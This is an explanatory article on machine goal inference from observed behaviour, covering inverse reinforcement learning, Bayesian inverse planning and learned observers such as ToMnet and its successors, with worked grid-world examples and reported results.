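# Inferring agents' goals from observed behaviour with learned predictors

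## What an observer of behaviour sees and what it infers

Goal inference means using a record of what an agent did to work out what it is trying to achieve. People do this constantly with one another, and psychologists call the wider ability, which also covers beliefs and intentions, theory of mind. A machine needs some version of it to anticipate people or act on their behalf. Two established methods, inverse reinforcement learning and Bayesian inverse planning, assume a model of how the agent plans and work backwards from its behaviour to its goal. A newer approach, dating from 2018, trains a neural network on the past behaviour of many agents to predict what an unfamiliar one will do next.

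### One agent, two maps

An agent starts in column 1, row 2 of a grid with seven columns and seven rows. There is a green object in column 3, row 1 and a pink one in column 5, row 4. The agent goes four squares east and two north, passing right beside the green object, and takes the pink one, which ends the episode. An observer then has to predict where the agent will go on the next map, where the two objects have swapped places.

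Most people would predict that the agent will go for the pink object again, and they are probably right. We need a few terms to explain how a program could reach the same answer. The observer is the person or program that watches the agent. It sees the environment, which consists of the possible states (where the agent and the objects are), the available actions (here, a step in one of four directions) and the dynamics (the rule that gives the next state for each state and action). It also sees the trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from the start of the episode to the end.

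The observer does not see the agent's reward function, discount factor or policy. The reward function assigns a gain or loss to each state or action. The discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, so the agent values a sequence of rewards at r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state, and an optimal policy maximises the expected value of that sum.

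*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, follows convention and groups all of this except the policy into a Markov decision process. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) instead assigns the states, actions and dynamics to the environment, and the rewards and discount factor to the agent. This split suits goal inference because different agents can then cross the same grid for different reasons, and an observer can follow one agent across different grids.

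In the basic goal-seeking experiment, an agent gained a reward between 0 and 1 for taking an object and lost 0.01 for every move. In the small grid, the rewards might be 0.8 for pink and 0.2 for green. With no discounting, pink is six moves away and worth 0.8 − 6 × 0.01 = 0.74, while green is three moves away and worth 0.2 − 3 × 0.01 = 0.17, so the agent walks past green to reach pink. An impatient agent with the same rewards but γ = 0.5 takes green instead. Ignoring the small penalty for moving, the pink reward arrives on the sixth move and counts for 0.8 × 0.5⁵ = 0.025, while the green reward arrives on the third and counts for 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05.

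A goal is narrower than a reward function. It is the outcome an agent pursues in one episode, and it can change from map to map while the reward function stays the same. Consistent with this, the observer that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained predicted that an agent with a preference for pink would take a blue object when stuck in a chamber with it, because that would end the episode and stop the penalties.

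### Copying, predicting and inferring

Replaying the six recorded moves on the second map takes the agent to column 5, row 4, where the green object now is. On the way, the agent passes the pink object without stopping.

Imitation learning, which is less crude than a replay, fits a policy to recorded pairs of states and actions by ordinary supervised learning. Rawat and Rust point out that it does so without assuming the actions were optimal. But with data from a single map, the policy learns at most rules such as "go east from column 1, row 2". The data don't identify the pink object as the reason for going east. With thousands of maps, the learner may well pick up "head for pink", but only for this agent. If the next agent prefers green, the learner has to start over.

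Predicting an agent differs from copying it. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that an observer need not be able to carry out the behaviour it predicts, and that it may forecast something coarser than single moves, such as which object the agent will take. The agent may also know less than the observer or have systematic biases, and a good forecast has to include the resulting mistakes. For example, a robot learning to cook from a clumsy cook should leave out the spills, but an observer predicting what the cook will do should include them.

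An observer can copy or predict an agent's behaviour well without knowing what the agent wants. Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved this for copying in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. For prediction, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of models trained on large sets of movement data in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. Such a model can learn that people with a certain history tend to visit certain places, but it cannot predict what they would do if they came to believe one of those places was closed.

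A good prediction score is weak evidence that an observer has represented a goal, at least while the maps stay the same. The swapped map is a harder test because an observer that predicts well there, after briefly observing a new agent, must have carried over something from the first map that functions like a preference for pink.

### Working backwards from a planner

In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) call a model that predicts behaviour from goals and beliefs a "forward model", and one that infers goals and beliefs from behaviour an "inverse model". Both older methods build the inverse model from a forward model.

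Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A typical algorithm proposes a reward function, finds the best policy under it, compares that policy with what the agent did, and adjusts the reward function until the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Much of the computation goes into solving a new planning problem for each proposed reward function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that the standard planning algorithms need a complete model of the dynamics and require a lot of computation when there are many states and actions.

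The small grid is easy enough to do by hand. Suppose the observer knows that a move costs 0.01 and that the agent does not discount. Taking pink in six moves was at least as good as taking green in three, so

r(pink) − 0.06 ≥ r(green) − 0.03,

which means pink is worth at least 0.03 more than green. That is everything the choice between the two objects reveals. Rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 satisfy the condition, and so do 0.5 and 0.4. On the swapped map both pairs predict pink. Put the pink object twenty moves further away than the green one, however, and they disagree: an advantage of 0.6 covers the extra cost of 0.2, and an advantage of 0.1 does not.

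A single behaviour is almost always consistent with many reward functions, so every algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them. Ng and Russell favoured the reward function that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. Most later methods treat the agent as noisy and use probabilities, because real demonstrations sometimes include mistakes, which a rule that assumes perfect behaviour cannot explain.

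The search is worthwhile because a reward function is compact and tends to still apply when the scene changes. Two numbers and a penalty per move replace a list of actions covering every square of every possible map. The method also scales far beyond toy grids. In what Rawat and Rust believe is its largest published application, Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting function has 360 million parameters, and recommendations based on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

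### Scoring each goal

Bayesian inverse planning starts with a list of possible goals and scores each by how well it explains the behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write the rule as

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the goal was before the agent moved. The term before it comes from an assumed planner, which picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value). An action's value is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action. When β is high, the agent almost always takes the best action, and when β is zero, it moves at random.

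The calculation for the first map assumes that each move costs 1, β is 1 and the two objects have equal priors. To simplify the arithmetic, it also assumes that the agent can walk over an object it does not want. A step towards the goal is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely as a step away from it.

| Move | Probability if the goal is green | Probability if the goal is pink | P(pink) after the move |
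|---|---|---|---|
| 1, east | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 2, east | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 3, east | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 4, east | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| 5, north | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.998 |

The first two moves bring the agent closer to both objects, so they don't help the observer tell which one is the goal. The green object is then one step south, but the agent moves east. This raises the probability that the pink object is the goal from 0.50 to 0.82.

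The figure depends on the assumed β and prior. With β at 0.25, which describes a much sloppier agent, the same three moves raise the probability of pink to only 0.59. With β back at 1 but a prior of 0.2 for pink, they raise it to 0.53.

A forecast comes from averaging over the goals that remain possible:

P(next actions | actions so far) = Σ P(next actions | goal) × P(goal | actions so far),

where the sum runs over the goals and the environment enters every term. After the third move this gives 0.37 each for east and north, and 0.13 each for west and south. To forecast behaviour on the swapped map, the observer keeps the probabilities for the goals and runs the planner on the new layout. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already used the approach to predict actions in new situations and under changed constraints.

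People's judgements follow a similar course. In the first experiment of the 2009 paper, 16 participants watched animated agents move through mazes with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. People rated two goals about equally while the agent's path was essentially the shortest route to both, then settled on one once the agent turned. Opening a gap in a wall changed the ratings even when the path stayed the same, because an agent that walks round a wall when it could have cut through to goal B is probably heading somewhere else. This is good evidence that people's reasoning in simple mazes roughly matches the formula. Whether the formula finds a real agent's true goal depends on whether that agent plans in anything like the assumed way.

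### What a learned predictor changes

That dependence is the main reason to try something else. Doering and colleagues say that inverse planning needs hand-specified dynamics and likelihood functions, and that these rarely hold outside controlled settings. An observer also can't infer both the planner and the reward function from behaviour alone. For example, an agent that walks past green may dislike green, or it may like green and plan badly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier impossibility results that a method must either assume the link between rewards and behaviour or learn it from data.

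A learned predictor is trained on the behaviour of many agents. The network takes some of an agent's past behaviour as input and predicts what that agent does on another map, and training adjusts the weights according to the error. The weights come to encode how past behaviour relates to future behaviour in that population. The network can then make predictions about a new agent in one pass, without searching through reward functions or planning for each candidate goal. Rabinowitz and colleagues, who introduced the approach with their observer ToMnet, value this speed highly because an observer has to keep up with the agent it is watching. ToMnet learns from behaviour alone and needs no explicit reward function. Schwarzer and colleagues instead train on behaviour paired with known rewards, and their network outputs a reward function. Their method can even use gestures, which point to a goal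 without pursuing it, provided that the network was trained on the same kind of behaviour.

The drawback of learned predictors is the number of examples they need. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, report a calculation by the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million training samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant who learned that way would need some 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day, so infants plainly learn from fewer examples. Ho and Griffiths review a similar trade-off in a simpler problem, predicting how people choose between gambles. With 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models built on psychological theory tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning, but with more than 10,000 pairs an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory.

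A trained network is also harder to interpret than inverse planning, which has an explicit probability for "the goal is pink" that a researcher can read or change. The network has a vector of numbers, and no part of it is guaranteed to correspond to a goal.

Inferring goals from behaviour matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want, because people find it hard to write their wishes down as a reward function. Rawat and Rust repeat an example from Christiano and colleagues, that nobody knows quite what reward would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. An alternative is value learning, which *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as learning explicit specifications of values from human demonstrations. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure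 of Human Values*, objects that people care about far more than their actions can show, so a machine has to predict most of their values from a small sample. He thinks this is possible because human values have a rational structure that would let a machine infer some of them from others as well as from behaviour.

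## Training an observer on many agents

An observer that sees only a few episodes of a new agent's behaviour needs prior information about which goals agents tend to have and how they tend to behave. In Bayesian inverse planning, the designer supplies this information as a prior and a planner. ToMnet learns it by training on many other agents.

### The training loop

Rabinowitz and colleagues put the network through the same exercise millions of times:

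1. Draw an agent from the population. The observer receives no name or label for it.
2. Let the agent act in a few randomly generated environments and give the observer these past episodes.
3. Put the same agent in a new environment and give the observer a state from it, the query state, sometimes together with the moves that led up to it.
4. Have the observer predict what the agent does from there.
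5. Compare the prediction with what the agent did, adjust the network's weights to reduce the error, and start again with another agent.

They handled agents in batches of 16 and averaged the errors over each batch before making an adjustment. The simplest experiment took 40,000 batches and the others took 2 million each. Two million batches of 16 make 32 million examples, presumably the source of Jara-Ettinger's figure. The observer sees the whole grid and every action, even when the agent sees only part of the grid.

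Because the agent keeps changing, the weights can only store what helps with the whole population, for example that agents walk round walls or that most of them have one favourite object. Facts about an individual, such as a liking for pink, have to come from its past episodes, which the network condenses into a short vector called the character embedding. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and a new agent changes only the embedding. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a prior and the embedding to a posterior. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning because the network learns how to learn about a new agent.

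In several experiments, the number of past episodes also varied between examples and was sometimes zero. With no past episodes, the network has to predict from the query state alone, which trains it to rely on what is typical.

### Agents that act at random

Rabinowitz and colleagues first tried the loop on agents without goals, because the ideal prediction for such agents has an exact formula. Each agent had five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) and a fixed probability for each, which it used on every square of every map. The probabilities came from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random sets of numbers that add up to one. Its parameter α controls how lopsided the probabilities are. An agent almost always repeats a single action when α is 0.01, while most agents spread their choices fairly widely when α is 3. All the agents drawn with the same α form a "species".

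For each species they sampled 1,000 agents and trained a separate observer. It received between zero and ten past episodes, each only one move long, and had to predict the agent's first move on a new map. If the agent has taken a particular action n times in N sightings, the ideal prediction for that action is

P(same action next) = (n + α) / (N + 5α).

The formula treats the observer as if it had already seen each action α times before observing the agent. When α = 0.01, these imaginary observations have almost no weight, so one real observation largely determines the prediction. When α = 3, there are fifteen imaginary observations in total, and one real observation barely changes the prediction.

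| Sightings, all of the same action | Prediction at α = 0.01 | Prediction at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The trained networks came close to these answers without being given the formula. Among the α = 3 agents whose one past episode was a move to the left, a quarter go left again on the new map, and the rest divide evenly among the other four actions. The training penalty is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the agent's action. A network that assigns 0.25 to left and 0.1875 to each alternative has an average loss of 1.60 on these agents. If it assigned 0.96 to left, as it should for the other species, its average loss would be 3.50. The average loss is lowest when the predictions match the frequencies, which are already the Bayesian answer. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*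 (2019) explains that, in general, the way the training loop draws its samples filters them according to Bayes' rule, so a network that fits the samples needs no separate Bayesian calculation.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out the argument for any family of prediction tasks. Let ξ be the best predictor available to someone who knows the population but not which member of it they are facing. For a network π, the expected extra log loss compared with ξ is

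E[−log π] − E[−log ξ] = KL(ξ ‖ π) ≥ 0,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero only when they are the same, so driving the loss to its minimum turns the network into the Bayesian predictor. Their own test case is a two-action version of the random agents: coins with a bias drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After n heads in N tosses the ideal prediction is (n + 1)/(N + 2).

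The result holds only if the network can represent the ideal predictor and training reaches it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) calls these conditions realizability and convergence, and warns that neither is obvious for a real network trained in small batches. The evidence is good on simple problems. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared meta-trained networks with exact Bayesian solutions on a number of prediction and gambling tasks. The two behaved alike and had a similar computational structure, in that one could approximately simulate the other. Rabinowitz and colleagues say that ToMnet's result on random agents should not be surprising. It is useful as a check that the method works before the agents become too complicated for an exact answer.

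"Machine Theory of Mind" also reports training a network on both species together, so that the observer has to infer which kind of agent it is watching. Suppose that half the agents have α = 0.01 (nearly deterministic) and half have α = 3. The observer learns nothing about the species from the first action, since every action is equally likely at the start in both. The ideal prediction for a repeat is therefore 0.61, midway between 0.96 for the first species and 0.25 for the second. If the agent does repeat the action, the probability that it belongs to the near-deterministic species rises to 0.79, and the probability that it takes the same action a third time is 0.84. If it does something different, the probability that it is near-deterministic drops to 0.05. ToMnet learned to expect both kinds of agent and adjusted its predictions accordingly. An observer trained on only one species applies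 that species' prior to every agent, which makes its predictions worse for agents from other species.

### More agents or more episodes

Even a perfect observer gives only 0.25 after one sighting of an α = 3 agent. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate this kind of error from the kind that training can remove. For predictions scored by squared error, they write

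total error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained network and the ideal predictor. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the current task that remains even with the ideal predictor, and only more examples of that task reduce it. In a mixture of task types, uncertainty about the type falls exponentially as examples arrive. Similarly, two moves are usually enough to tell the two random species apart.

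Their bound on the Bayes gap is informative about how to spend a data budget. Suppose there are N training tasks with p examples each, and the network learns m features. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a term for how well the network can approximate the ideal predictor at all, the bound is proportional to

m/(pN) + 1/N.

In the theorem's terms, each agent is a task and each past episode is an example. More episodes per agent shrink the m/(pN) term but not the 1/N term, which falls only as the number of agents grows. A thousand episodes from each of ten agents are therefore no substitute for ten episodes from each of a thousand agents. The theorem covers regression problems and a simplified transformer, so for ToMnet it is only a rule of thumb. The rule makes sense, because a network has to observe many agents to learn how they differ.

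### The three parts of ToMnet

ToMnet consists of three networks that train together. Their common input is a stack of 11 × 11 layers. One layer marks the walls, another marks the agent, and each object has its own. Five more layers encode the action, each with the same value on every square.

The character net takes the past episodes. It runs each of them through the same network f, which turns an episode τ into a vector of two or eight numbers, and adds the results:

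e_char = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τ_N).

The mental-state net takes the character embedding and the current episode up to the moment before the query, and produces the mental-state embedding. This embedding is much larger than the character embedding. It is an 11 × 11 map with 32 numbers per square, so it can record where on the grid something happened. At the start of an episode, the mental-state embedding is all zeros.

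The prediction net takes both embeddings and the query state as input. After a shared set of layers, it splits into separate outputs for the next action, the objects the agent will take and the places it will visit, each with its own loss. These losses are the only training signal in the basic design, so the character net learns to produce whatever embeddings improve the predictions.

Adding up the episodes fits the problem. Rabinowitz and colleagues assume that an agent carries no memory from one episode to the next, so the episodes could have come in any order. Wakayama and Suzuki show that for examples of this kind the ideal prediction doesn't depend on the order, and a sum doesn't either. A sum also works for any number of episodes, and is zero when there are none.

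For the random agents, the ideal summary of the sightings is a sum. If each sighting is a list of five numbers, with a 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others, adding the lists gives the count of each action, which is the only data the Dirichlet formula uses. For that experiment, ToMnet used a recurrent network, which processes the episodes in sequence, but Rabinowitz and colleagues got similar results with many architectures. The trained network's two-number embeddings spread out in separate directions according to which action each agent had taken most.

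Several later systems take the average instead. This keeps the embedding on the same scale regardless of the number of episodes, but it can discard information. For example, one move to the left and five moves to the left have the same average, but the ideal prediction at α = 3 is 0.25 after one move and 0.40 after five. If the number of episodes is fixed, the choice makes no real difference.

### Testing the parts

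The observer needed no mental-state net for the random agents, because their behaviour didn't depend on anything earlier in the episode. To measure what each part of the observer contributes, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that were neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning, which is trial and error for reward. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a subgoal and another 1 for then taking its favourite of four objects. Taking any other object ended the episode and earned nothing.

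These agents came in three species. Blind agents had a memory but sensed only their own previous action and reward. The two sighted species saw a window of 5 × 5 squares around them, and only one had a memory. Three species, four favourite objects and ten training runs gave 120 agents for training the observer, and ten further runs gave another 120 for testing it.

The figure 120 overstates the variety somewhat. Rabinowitz and colleagues made four agents from each trained network by swapping the object channels in its input, so that a network trained to seek the blue object behaved as if trained to seek the pink one. Each set therefore contains 30 separately trained networks. The team also kept only the 20 best of 33 runs in each condition, which removed the incompetent agents. The test uses new agents of familiar kinds, and predicting the behaviour of unfamiliar kinds is harder.

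For each test agent, the observer received four full past episodes and the current episode up to a random point. The losses below are for these agents, and lower is better.

| Observer | Next action | Objects taken | Places visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither net | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Mental-state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Both nets | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
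| Both, mental-state embeddings shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |
| Both, character embeddings shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |

Guessing uniformly among five actions gives a loss of 1.61. The observer with neither net does much better using only the current state and the population's habits. An action loss of 1.12 corresponds to giving the true action a probability of about 0.33 (a geometric average), and a loss of 0.73 corresponds to about 0.48.

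The character net alone reduces the next-action loss by 0.26, and the mental-state net alone reduces it by 0.14. Together they reduce it by 0.39, almost exactly the sum, so the two embeddings seem to hold largely different information. For object predictions, however, the character net accounts for nearly all of the improvement, as one would expect if an agent's favourite object stays the same from episode to episode.

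The observer with both nets did about as well on the test agents (action loss 0.73) as on the training agents (0.72). With only the mental-state net, the gap was wider (0.98 against 0.83). Perhaps that network had learned to recognise particular training agents from the way they moved. The table has a single figure for each condition and no error bars, so a difference of 0.02 means little.

For the last two rows, Rabinowitz and colleagues took the trained observer and swapped embeddings among the agents in a batch, so that each prediction relied on a summary of a different agent. With the wrong character embedding, the action loss rose to 1.69, which is worse than uniform guessing and far worse than having no embedding. The loss was this high because the observer relied on the embedding to make confident predictions, and those predictions were now wrong. Swapping embeddings leaves the network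 the same size, so the result rules out the possibility that the character net helps merely by making the network bigger, and shows that the embedding's content has to match the agent.

The value of knowing the agent's character is closer to the drop in action loss from 0.98 to 0.73, which comes from adding the character net to an observer that already has the mental-state net, than to the rise from 0.73 to 1.69. The action loss doesn't show what the embedding contains, because a vector that recorded only whether the agent was blind or sighted would also help to predict moves. The rise in object loss from 0.14 to 0.78 is better evidence that the embedding holds something like a preference, since that loss depends on which object the agent takes.

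### Later designs

In ToMnet, the character embedding is one more input to the prediction net, alongside the grid. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, argue that character should more directly influence how the predictor works. Suppose there is a green object and a pink object, one to the north of the agent and one to the south. The observer should predict "north" if the object to the north is the colour the agent likes. Write the layout as +1 if green is to the north and −1 if pink is, and the taste as +1 if the agent likes green and −1 if it likes pink. The answer is then the product of the two, with +1 meaning north and −1 meaning south. No weighted sum of the two numbers gives this answer. A network with several layers, like ToMnet, can compute the product, but only if it learns to during training.

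Their observer, Trait-ToM, has the multiplication built in. A second network, known as a hypernetwork, takes the character embedding and outputs the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ of the last part of the predictor:

h = σ(W₁ x + b₁), output = W₂ h + b₂,

where x describes the current state and the agent's recent moves, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Every agent thus gets its own predictor, which changes as the observer sees more of its past.

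Nguyen and colleagues compared the two designs on agents that look for a key and then a door in their favourite colour. The 32 types of agent combined four colours, four fields of view and two ways of searching (wandering at random, or guessing a location and checking it). The observers had about the same number of parameters and saw three past episodes. They also trained on labels for the agent's current sub-plan (finding an object, going to it or picking it up), which a camera would not record. The results below are percentages correct for the agents that guess and check, averaged over six runs.

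| Order of training | Observer | Next action | Sub-plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types mixed | ToMnet | 59.6 | 75.9 |
| All types mixed | Trait-ToM | 60.5 | 82.1 |
| One type at a time, guessers first | ToMnet | 54.3 | 53.4 |
| One type at a time, guessers first | Trait-ToM | 54.4 | 56.5 |
| One type at a time, wanderers first | ToMnet | 50.3 | 46.6 |
| One type at a time, wanderers first | Trait-ToM | 52.9 | 54.6 |

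Trait-ToM outperforms ToMnet in every comparison, though its margin on the next action is sometimes tiny. The gain came mostly when an agent was about to turn. Both observers could predict a step forward from the current path, whereas a turn depends more on the type of agent. The order in which the observer trains on the agents matters far more than the observer's design. ToMnet's accuracy on sub-plans is 29 points higher when it trains on all types mixed together than when it trains on one type at a time, starting with the wanderers. Replacing ToMnet with Trait-ToM adds between 3 and 8 points. A simulator can draw a fresh mixture of agents for every batch, but a robot that works for one household and then for another wouldn't get its data that way.

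The same group took up another weakness in *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). A single vector has to summarise every past episode before the observer knows what the query will be, and a brief but telling event can get lost in it. Their observer, ToMMY, keeps the details. It stores a record of each time step of each past episode under a key, a vector that describes the situation. To make a prediction, it selects the ten moments of the current episode that most resemble the present state and uses each of them as a search term q. Every stored record counts in proportion to

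exp(cos(q, k) / β),

where k is the record's key, the cosine measures how similar the two vectors are, and a small β concentrates the search on the closest matches. ToMMY still computes a character embedding as well.

The test environment was a row of rooms, and the observer could see only the room that the agent was in. The agent picked up a ball of its favourite colour in the first room, then walked on, ignoring other balls. Over four runs, ToMMY predicted the favourite colour better than ToMnet, both with three rooms, as in training, and with five. Its search weights peaked at the point in the past episode when the agent picked up the ball, so it was apparently finding the right evidence. ToMMY was also more accurate in a harder version, in which the agent revealed its goal halfway through the current episode and the observer had to recall it later, along with where some keys had been.

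Agents pick things up far less often than they walk, and even observers with memory failed to predict pickups when trained on the raw data. Observers predicted pickups correctly only when their training data was rebalanced so that rare actions appeared more often. As with the mixed batches, the choice of training examples solved a problem that the architecture could not.

Doering and colleagues drop ToMnet's assumption that past episodes are interchangeable. In their simulated town, pedestrians walk to one of 24 places and may wrongly believe that some of them are closed. If a person used to visit a café every day but hasn't been there lately, the order of events is evidence, and summing over all the visits would discard it. Doering and colleagues therefore give the observer ten episodes that show the agent's general habits and, through a separate network, five recent ones.

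Doering and colleagues' results also show that past episodes don't automatically help. They tested observers on new agents whose combinations of mistaken beliefs had not occurred in training. After a quarter of the walk, an observer given only the current path predicted the right destination 10 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for one also given the past episodes. By the end of the walk, the figures were 44 per cent with the current path alone and 42 per cent with the past episodes as well. Final accuracy rose to 56 per cent when they also trained the network on the agents' true preferences and beliefs and had it use its estimates of these to predict the destination. One likely reason the observers did poorly without this extra training is that they had only 15 training agents from which to learn how agents differ. Some recent systems don't model these differences at all. *HiVAE*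 (2026), which predicts goals from movement data, treats all agents identically and lists embeddings like ToMnet's as future work.

All these observers watch without taking part. A person or robot working in a team watches teammates while doing a job, sees only part of what they do, and influences their behaviour. *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) adapts ToMnet to this situation. Its observer predicts a teammate from its own partial view. Each part of the network also receives the observer's own reward weights, because a teammate may act differently depending on the observer's role, such as cook or waiter.

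Sequeira and colleagues used a simulated kitchen in which two agents make and serve soup. Seven reward profiles, including a cook, a server and one that only follows its partner, gave 21 pairs. They trained each pair by reinforcement learning and recorded 1,000 episodes per pair. The observer learned to predict the teammate's next action, several facts about its future behaviour, and whether each of its reward weights was positive, negative or zero. ToMnet, by contrast, never trains on rewards. The observer's embeddings are fed into a second network, a diffusion model that generates plans for the whole team, so the predictions affect what the observer does.

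Good predictions of a teammate's behaviour should help an agent cooperate with it. An agent given four earlier episodes of its teammate scored an average of 23.5 points per episode, where one delivered soup is worth 20. A planner that knew only its own reward weights scored 14.2, and two agents that had trained together scored 42.0. Using the embeddings therefore closed about a third of the gap between ignoring the teammate and having trained with it. All seven teammate profiles had appeared in training, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar kinds of teammate.

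Without any earlier episodes, the advantage disappeared. The agent had to build its character embedding from the first 100 steps of the episode it was playing, and it scored 12.5, no better than the planner that ignored its teammate. The observer gave the teammate's true profile a probability near 1 from the start when it had earlier episodes, but without them the probability climbed slowly and on average never exceeded 0.89. This was partly because there was little evidence early on, but also because the training had never included an example with fewer than four past episodes. Sequeira and colleagues recommend varying the number of past episodes in training, including zero, as Rabinowitz and colleagues had done for their random agents.

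## Predicting the agent's next action and the object it will take

Two of ToMnet's three outputs are predictions of the agent's next move and of the objects it will take before the episode ends. An observer can often predict the next move with no idea what the agent wants, but can seldom predict the objects that way.

### Two targets and their losses

For the next move, the observer assigns a probability to each of the five actions, and the five probabilities add up to one. If the agent is in state x and takes action a, the loss is

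L_action = −log π̂(a | x, e_char, e_mental),

where π̂ is the observer's estimate of the agent's policy, and e_char and e_mental are the character and mental-state embeddings. This is the log loss from the random-agent experiment. Giving the true action a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and giving it 0.1 costs 2.30.

Rabinowitz and colleagues call the forecast of objects consumption prediction. The observer gives each object its own probability ĉ_k, between 0 and 1. With c_k equal to 1 if the agent takes object k by the end of the episode and 0 if it doesn't, the loss is

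L_object = −Σ_k [c_k log ĉ_k + (1 − c_k) log(1 − ĉ_k)].

Suppose the observer gives the pink object a probability of 0.7 and three other objects 0.1 each, and the agent takes the pink one. The loss is 0.36 for the pink object plus 0.11 for each of the others, for a total of 0.67. The probabilities need not add up to one, because the number of objects taken can vary. Walls sometimes trap an agent, and it takes nothing before time runs out. In the mazes with a subgoal, which counts as a fifth object, a successful agent takes two objects.

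When exactly one outcome on a list must happen, a single probability distribution over the list is the natural choice, and Doering and colleagues use one for the 24 places in their town. When several outcomes or none may apply, a separate yes-or-no probability for each suits better. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses such probabilities for a player of the cooking game Overcooked. Its observer watches the player and estimates, for each intention on a predefined list, such as picking up an onion, whether the player has it at that moment.

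The idea also works in environments without objects to pick up. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) distinguishes action prediction, which covers the agent's next L actions, from event prediction, which gives the probability that some condition holds at least once in the next L steps. Its example of an event is a self-driving car running a red light within a minute. Consumption prediction is event prediction with L extended to the end of the episode.

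### What each target teaches

An agent is at the closed end of a corridor, with a green object and a pink object somewhere beyond the open end. Its next move is the same whichever object it wants, so an observer can predict the move almost perfectly without knowing anything about the goal. If the observer must also predict which object the agent will take, it can do no better than assign each a probability of 0.5, which gives a total log loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39. An observer that knows the goal has a loss close to zero.

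Goal recognition researchers measure this kind of overlap with worst-case distinctiveness, which *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) defines as the largest number of steps an agent can take before it reveals its goal. In the small grid it is two, since an agent heading for either object may start with two steps east. During those steps, telling the goals apart does not lower the network's action loss.

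The object loss trains the predictor to infer the agent's preferences from the first step of the episode onward. It ignores the route, so a direct walk to the pink object and a wandering one have the same label. This is a drawback for predicting where the agent will be in a moment, but an advantage for learning its preferences.

Predicting which object an agent will take requires a list of objects fixed in advance. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that their observer does not learn goals outside its predefined set, and ToMnet's object output has the same limitation. If an agent wanted only to stand in a corner, the correct answer for all four objects would be "no", and the observer would learn little about what the agent was doing instead. An agent can also take a different object from the one it wants, as the agent stuck in a chamber with the blue object did. Predicting actions requires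 no list of goals, and an episode of twenty moves contains twenty actions but only one final outcome.

### Agents that plan perfectly

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested both targets on agents that computed their best policy exactly, using value iteration, an algorithm that works out the best total reward available from every square. The agents chose at random between equally good moves. The grids were 11 × 11 squares, with up to four random walls and four objects in random places. An episode ended when the agent took an object, or after 31 steps.

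Each agent's rewards for the four objects came from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.01, so one object is usually worth nearly 1 and the other three nearly 0. Each move carries a penalty of 0.01, so 31 moves lose the agent only 0.31. An agent will therefore cross the whole grid for its favourite object if it can get there in time. This makes the object it takes close to a direct label for its preference, which is true of few real agents.

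In the first version, the observer saw one complete past episode and then predicted the agent's behaviour from its starting position on a new map. The past episode nearly always ended with the agent taking its favourite object, so it gave nearly the clearest possible evidence of what the agent preferred. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that the predictions qualitatively matched what the agents did.

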